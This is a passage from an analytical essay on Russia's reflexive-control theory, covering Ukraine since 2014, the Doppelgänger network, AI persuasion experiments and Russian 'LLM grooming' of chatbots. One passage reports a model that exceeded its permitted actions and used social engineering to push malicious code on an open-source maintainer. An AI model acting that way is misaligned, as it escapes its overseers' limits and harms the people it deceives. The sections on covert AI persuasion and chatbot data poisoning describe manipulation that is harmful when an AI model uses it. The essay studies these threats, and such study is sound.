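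Snegovaya quotes a different explanation for the denials from Samuel Charap, then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies. In his view, Moscow may have lied to preserve the international order. Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council and benefits from rules that other states obey. The Kremlin thinks that great powers, including the United States, can break those rules but must disguise the violation so that other states don't do the same. This explanation fits Russia's different handling of Crimea and eastern Ukraine rather well. In Crimea, Russia could cite Kosovo's declaration of independence as a precedent, and it eventually defended what it had done. It had no such precedent for fighting in Donetsk and Luhansk, and it kept denying its role there.

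The denials did bring Russia one concrete benefit. Russia signed the Minsk II ceasefire agreement of February 2015 as an outside power rather than a party to the war, so most of the obligations fell on Ukraine, a point Kasapoglu also makes. But the Russian-backed separatists often stepped up their attacks before and after ceasefire talks. This gave Ukraine a strong reason to accept poor terms even if it believed none of Russia's statements, and its government certainly knew who it was fighting.

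Snegovaya did not think that Russia was winning over the public. In *Kremlin Is Losing the Information War*, a newspaper column from the same month, Snegovaya (2015) answered analysts who believed Moscow had imposed its view of the conflict on the rest of the world. The report cites an April 2014 Gallup poll in which 35% of people in eastern Ukraine and 28% in the south thought Russia's role in the crisis was mostly positive, compared with fewer than 3% in the rest of the country outside Crimea. It also shows that the share of Germans with a favourable view of Russia fell from 50% in 2010 to 27% in June 2015.

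After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian officials blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet and also a Ukrainian ground-launched missile. A former separatist leader proposed that the passengers had died before take-off. Snegovaya thinks the clumsy fakes helped convince the Western public that Russian-backed fighters had shot the plane down. An analyst looking for reflexive control could still call the contradictions "overload", one of Komov's methods. But if consistent and inconsistent stories both count as evidence of reflexive control, neither is strong evidence.

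### Nuclear threats

Snegovaya also argues that Russian threats of escalation, including nuclear threats, deterred Western leaders from arming Ukraine. This argument is more promising than the one about denials, because it concerns a specific decision, and threats give leaders a reason to make it.

Such a threat may not be reflexive control, though. Thomas's 2004 article says that the controlling side keeps the decision it wants strictly secret. A government that says "do not send these weapons" has announced the decision it wants, which is ordinary deterrence. The threat is closer to Lefebvre's idea if it gives a false picture of whoever makes it. The methods Ionov lists include drawing attention to one's own irrational behaviour, or handing power to someone irresponsible, so that the opponent overestimates the risk. Snegovaya suspects that Moscow was doing something similar when it talked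 of a nuclear threat from NATO, which made the Russian government look unpredictable.

Establishing cause is still a problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a Western government values the benefit of sending arms at 2 and the loss from a wider war at 100. It should send the arms only if it thinks the chance of their causing such a war is below 2%. Russia then makes a threat, and the government's estimate rises to 5%, so it should no longer send them.

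| Estimate before the threat | Decision without the threat | Decision after the threat | Did the threat change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send arms | Refuse | Yes |
| 3% | Refuse | Refuse | No |

In both rows, an outside observer sees a threat followed by a refusal. To tell the two cases apart, the observer needs evidence of what the government believed before the threat. Leaders who care less about Ukraine will also have a lower threshold for refusing, so the more reluctant they already were, the less the threat had to sway them.

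Later events show that the threats had limited effect. The United States began supplying anti-tank missiles in 2018. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Western governments sent rocket artillery, then tanks and then fighter aircraft, while Russian officials kept making nuclear threats. The threats may well have slowed these deliveries, which would have helped Russia considerably. But limited stocks, training needs and domestic politics also slowed them, and the order of events can't show how much of the delay was due to fear.

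### The 2022 invasion

Jelmar de Kievit, a second lieutenant in the Dutch marines, applied the theory to the 2022 invasion in a 2023 article based on a bachelor's thesis. He uses Komov's eleven methods and adds a twelfth, "disruption", for attacks on computers and other technical systems. He finds nine of the twelve in the run-up to the invasion and its first months, and concludes that most of them did not have the intended effect.

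These failures are more informative than the supposed successes of 2014, because in several cases the decision that Russia wanted is fairly plain:

| Russian action | Decision sought, according to de Kievit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that President Volodymyr Zelensky was a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet | Ukrainians welcome Russian troops | Civilians in the south dug trenches and reported troop movements |
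| Putin's 2021 essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians | Ukrainians decline to fight | The army turned volunteers away for lack of weapons |
| A broadcast by Putin, calls from Russian generals and mass text messages to officers | The army overthrows the government or stands aside | No coup |
| A faked video of Zelensky surrendering | Soldiers surrender | Zelensky debunked it almost at once |
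| The destruction of Mariupol | Other surrounded cities give up | Ukraine refused to surrender Sievierodonetsk, but withdrew about a week later |
| Decoy aircraft | Air defences fire and give away their positions | Some did |

The decoys come closest to meeting all four conditions. The controller wants the operator to switch on the radar and fire, knows what a radar operator looks for, and supplies it. But decoys are also a standard trick of air warfare that planners could devise without Lefebvre's theory. At Sievierodonetsk, Russian forces had almost surrounded the city, which was reason enough for Ukrainian forces to withdraw.

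"Disruption" mostly falls outside the theory. In the first minutes of the invasion, hackers cut off a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used for communications, and other malware wiped government computers. These attacks resemble Lefebvre's "destructive" kind of reflexive control, but they did not give anyone a reason to choose one course over another.

De Kievit's strongest case is the position of the Ukrainian army. Its best units were near the Donbas, in the east, when the invasion began, and Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one. De Kievit argues that Moscow encouraged this deployment. It passed off its build-up as exercises, which suggested at most a limited incursion. Putin's essay mentioned the Donbas six times. Russia also sent landing ships to the Black Sea through waters where NATO was bound to see them and tell Kyiv, even though some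 experts thought moving the troops overland to Crimea would have made more sense.

The ships are a good example of a message designed for a known recipient. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years, and armies tend to keep their best units where the fighting is, which could also explain why Kyiv was so thinly defended. Showing that the essay or the ships made a difference would require Ukrainian plans or testimony about the reasons. The categories don't help much either. De Kievit classifies the case as "pacification" and "distraction", but Komov's "deception", which means getting the enemy to move forces to a threatened region, seems to fit at least as well. It is not among the nine methods found.

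The article treats it as clear that Russian planners used the theory. Its evidence is partly the resemblance between Russian operations and the theory, and partly two speeches by senior officers, which de Kievit describes as "hinting at" reflexive control. In one, Gerasimov recommended four non-military measures for every military one, a recommendation that doesn't address how opponents make decisions.

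Another piece of evidence is a bloodied vest from Bucha, near Kyiv, that belonged to a Russian riot police officer. The presence of riot police among the front-line units suggests that Moscow expected to be controlling crowds within days. De Kievit takes this as a sign of confidence in reflexive control, but the planners may have believed that Ukraine would collapse anyway. Either way, their picture of how Ukrainians saw the situation was badly wrong, and reflexive control can't work without an accurate one.

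### The Doppelgänger network

Case studies like these infer the planners' intentions from what Russia did. Direct evidence from inside exists for one influence operation (an organised effort to change what a foreign public or government believes or does). *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian news outlet The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Agency for Social Design. The agency coordinated a network that Western journalists call Doppelgänger. Since 2022, the network has been planting fake stories, many of them made to look as if they came from real Western news outlets.

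Its task was "natively promoting Russian narratives in unfriendly countries", which does not specify a decision that anyone was meant to make. In an assignment from June 2024, an operative was told to "come up with something" to discredit the Paris Olympics, including guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections. Perhaps someone higher up wanted tourists to stay away, but that aim does not appear in the assignment. The staff call themselves "ideological troops" and "social architects", which sounds more like political public relations than like Lefebvre.

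The network's staff study their targets by using AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country. This amounts to a rough model, though of a whole public.

As evidence of its success, the agency kept a folder for the Presidential Administration that included both reposts of a story about a yacht supposedly bought for Zelensky and articles debunking it. The story did reach American politicians. Within weeks of its appearance in late 2023, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had reposted it, and JD Vance, then a senator, had asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. But Vance had opposed aid to Ukraine since his 2022 Senate campaign, and although he used the story to argue his position, there is no sign that he held it because of the story.

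The agency reported reposts and debunkings, which measure attention, to the officials it worked for. Snegovaya notes that KGB officers used to exaggerate the success of their disinformation to get promotions and bonuses. Lyndell concludes that the network has had more failures than successes.

Press coverage can similarly make an operation seem bigger than it is. In the summer of 2026, pro-Russian fakes targeted Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal ahead of the 2027 French presidential election. According to *Ingérences russes* (2026), a report from the French broadcaster RTL, the media covered the fakes widely, but very few internet users saw them directly.

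The people behind such fakes may be seeking this coverage, counting on journalists to spread the fakes by exposing them. That would be reflexive control, with the press as the target and publication as the decision the operators wanted it to make. The debunkings in the Doppelgänger folder show that the agency was happy to take credit for this kind of attention, but not that it planned for it. An agency that has to justify its budget would probably have saved them anyway.

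## What evidence on AI persuasion adds

Russian officers wrote about machines and reflexive control well before chatbots existed, but they mostly treated the machine as the target. Thomas reports that in 1995 Colonel Leonenko thought computers might make reflexive control harder, because they process data and compare options fast enough to expose a deception, or easier, because they lack human intuition. Leonenko thought armies now had to deceive reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people, and called such machines "impassive in assessing what is occurring".

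Both predictions make sense in the north–south illustration. A computer would compare the defender's expected losses without error, but it would estimate the probability of a northern attack from sensor data. The staged trucks and radio traffic would make that data misleading too. The computer's speed would help only if it also checked the feint against other evidence, such as supplies moving south. Thomas's own example is Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces made NATO's sensor data misleading and NATO fired at fake targets.

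### The case for automated reflexive control

More recent writers tend to treat the machine as the persuader. Lefebvre's controller needs an accurate picture of the opponent, which takes skilled staff and time. A general staff could do this work for one enemy commander. A large language model (an AI system trained on text that can write and converse) might do it for millions of people at once, building a picture of each person it talks to and choosing the information most likely to lead that person to a given decision.

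*AI-Enhanced Reflexive Control*, an online presentation of work by Jacob and Angelov (2025), applies Lefebvre's term directly. It contrasts older, manual manipulation with an automated kind that adapts as it goes and targets whole populations. Its definition keeps the target's illusion of choice but does not require the manipulator to have chosen the target's decision in advance, so it covers a great deal of ordinary propaganda.

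Other papers make similar arguments from different theories. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) recommends analysing AI influence as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, anticipating how the other will respond. This is close to what X does with the feint. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) compares the AI system to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and keeps adjusting the heating. Its example is a person in a coffeehouse whose AI-powered glasses show a virtual couple talking, and the couple's conversation drifts towards whatever the system's operator wants to promote.

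The thermostat comparison shows a difference between AI persuasion and the theory of the 1960s. A thermostat corrects its errors without a model of the house. An AI system that gets many attempts to persuade the same person might also manage with a poor model of that person, which a general with one chance at a feint can't do. The comparison is limited, though, because a person, unlike a house, can become suspicious.

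It is also unclear how well current systems can model people. In *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior* (2026), a researcher who builds simulated populations warns that language models alone "are not sufficient to model human behavior". The researcher combines them with software agents that have memories and interact.

### Whether it helps to know the person

If the argument is right, an AI system should persuade people much better when it knows something about them. The largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found only a small benefit. In that test, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

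The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. They gave the model the person's initial rating and reasons, trained it on data that included participants' views and nine personal details such as age and party, or used all this information to train a second model that picked the most persuasive reply. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made a bigger difference, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

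Another part of the study is closer to Lefebvre's idea. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion, given the conversation so far, and sent the best of at least twelve candidates. The model roughly represents how the target reasons, though it mainly reflects how people reason in general. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones.

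Other experiments have produced conflicting results on personalisation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people discuss it with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile did significantly better than untailored ones. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects AI to influence politics more through large volumes of plausible information than through profiling.

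These results count against the simple version of the argument, in which a few personal details are enough. They are weaker evidence about a serious attempt to find the weak point in a commander's filter, because age, party and a short statement of opinion don't reveal which reports someone trusts. Even the conversations without personalisation were partly tailored, because the model replied to what each person wrote.

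### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems have become very persuasive without much tailoring. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven systems in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the systems outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set AI against skilled people, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved people's views on British policy issues by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, and it beat every group of humans:

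| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims.

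These systems persuade by supplying many premises, which is a different skill from the one Lefebvre described. His controller may need only one premise, if it is the right one for that opponent. The systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months later.

### From an opinion to a chosen decision

Persuasion can change someone's opinion without changing their decision. In the north–south illustration, the defender moves north only if they estimate the chance of an attack there at more than 0.625. Raising that estimate by 12 points, from 0.50 to 0.62, changes the defender's opinion considerably but leaves the deployment unchanged. If the defender had started at 0.55, the same increase would have brought the estimate to 0.67 and led them to move north.

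In an election, a campaign can gain from an average shift in opinion because some voters will be close to changing sides. Reflexive control often aims at one commander or cabinet, and a planner can't predict from an average across thousands of people whether that target will shift enough to decide differently.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured people's actions as well as their opinions. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, language models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, focusing on facts about the issue was among the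 best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

The effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This fits Snegovaya's concession that Moscow mainly encouraged Western leaders to do what they already wanted. It also suggests that a planner would do better to look for an opponent already inclined toward the desired decision than to try to convert one who isn't.

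The results for donations were similar. In the contest with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The experiment closest to reflexive control is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling participants. They found that persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books.

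This experiment meets three of the four conditions for a convincing case of reflexive control. The researchers decided in advance which choices to promote, people made those choices more often, and the randomized design shows that the promotion caused the increase. The fourth condition, that the message be built on a model of the target, is harder to judge. The chatbot gets some information about a reader's tastes during the conversation, but it may not need much to influence the choice. The stakes were also very low, and someone choosing a book has little reason to treat the chatbot as an enemy.

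### Targets who are on guard

Covert persuasion changed opinions much less when it had to fit into everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

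In Thomas's account of reflexive control, the controller keeps the desired decision strictly secret, but in this experiment the open attempt at persuasion did far better than the covert one. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to it. But a real covert operator would have the same problem. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

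Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't necessarily put people on guard either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

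A government that suspects a message comes from Moscow has much more reason to dispute it. Some modest defences also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from briefly teaching people about AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe experiments with 3,996 Americans in which language models substantially raised belief in conspiracy theories, but later corrections reversed the effect. Commanders and ministers have advisers whose job includes supplying corrections, though the advisers can be wrong.

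One incident did involve a specific decision by someone with a reason to be careful. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a model that went beyond its permitted actions while solving a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The decision sought from the maintainer was fixed before the persuasion began, as in Lefebvre's definition, although the model itself had chosen it.

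### AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that campaigns and intelligence agencies are using AI persuasion to visible effect and found none. We should expect to see such effects if AI can out-persuade the best humans. Successful covert operations would be hard to see, so their absence from the evidence doesn't rule them out, but it suggests that getting people into a long conversation is much harder when nobody is paying them to take part.

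Russia's security services have at least tried to use AI to learn more about people. Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026) report in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* that the FSB, the domestic security service, planned an assistant that would combine media monitoring with restricted databases so that officers could look up people and events. Such a tool could help someone profile a target, but the contractor never delivered a working system.

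According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Kremlin’s Information Warfare*, experts at a Moscow university believe the West wants to use AI to influence individual and collective decisions in Russia.

### Chatbots as the target

The clearest Russian plans involving AI aim to deceive chatbots, which raises Leonenko's question again. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) report for Bloomberg on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency (also translated as the Agency for Social Design), the sanctioned Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger. European officials and researchers think the files are genuine, and Bloomberg used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in them existed.

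The files describe plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence readers and chatbots. A document on Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. That target measures attempts and doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers. As in the Doppelgänger correspondence, the agency measures its success largely by attention. It credited a false story about Zelensky buying apartments in Dubai with 86 million views, 10 million of which came from 19 of its own contractors.

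Of the plans in the files, the one for Armenia comes closest to having a definite political goal. In April 2026, less than two months before the country's election, the agency proposed a copy of Wikipedia that would include invented crimes by a leading politician. Russian operators were also spreading false stories about the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who won the election decisively. A lawyer for the foundation that supports Wikipedia doubts that such copies can last, because they don't have enough editors to keep them up to date.

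Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified the Pravda network in 2024. The network has already published on a large scale. Odessa Journal's *Russia is introducing disinformation into chatbots and AI services worldwide* reports a warning from EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, that Russia is feeding language models false claims about the war in Ukraine. Some researchers call this practice "LLM grooming".

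Audits differ on how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. A team led by Maxim Alyukov, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August, found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The team concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly when better sources are missing, and that the citations are not good evidence of successful grooming.

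The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about claims the network had spread, and worded some questions as a believer or a propagandist might. Both audits tested models that developers have since replaced, so neither figure applies to today's chatbots.

The explanation based on missing sources fits a concern that Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, raised with Baker and Bengani. She thinks English-language chatbots may be able to resist the false material, but models in smaller languages are more exposed because companies have fewer specialists who can check sources in those languages. If so, the weak point in the machine's filter is a shortage of reliable text, and an operator can exploit it without knowing anything about the person who will ask the question.
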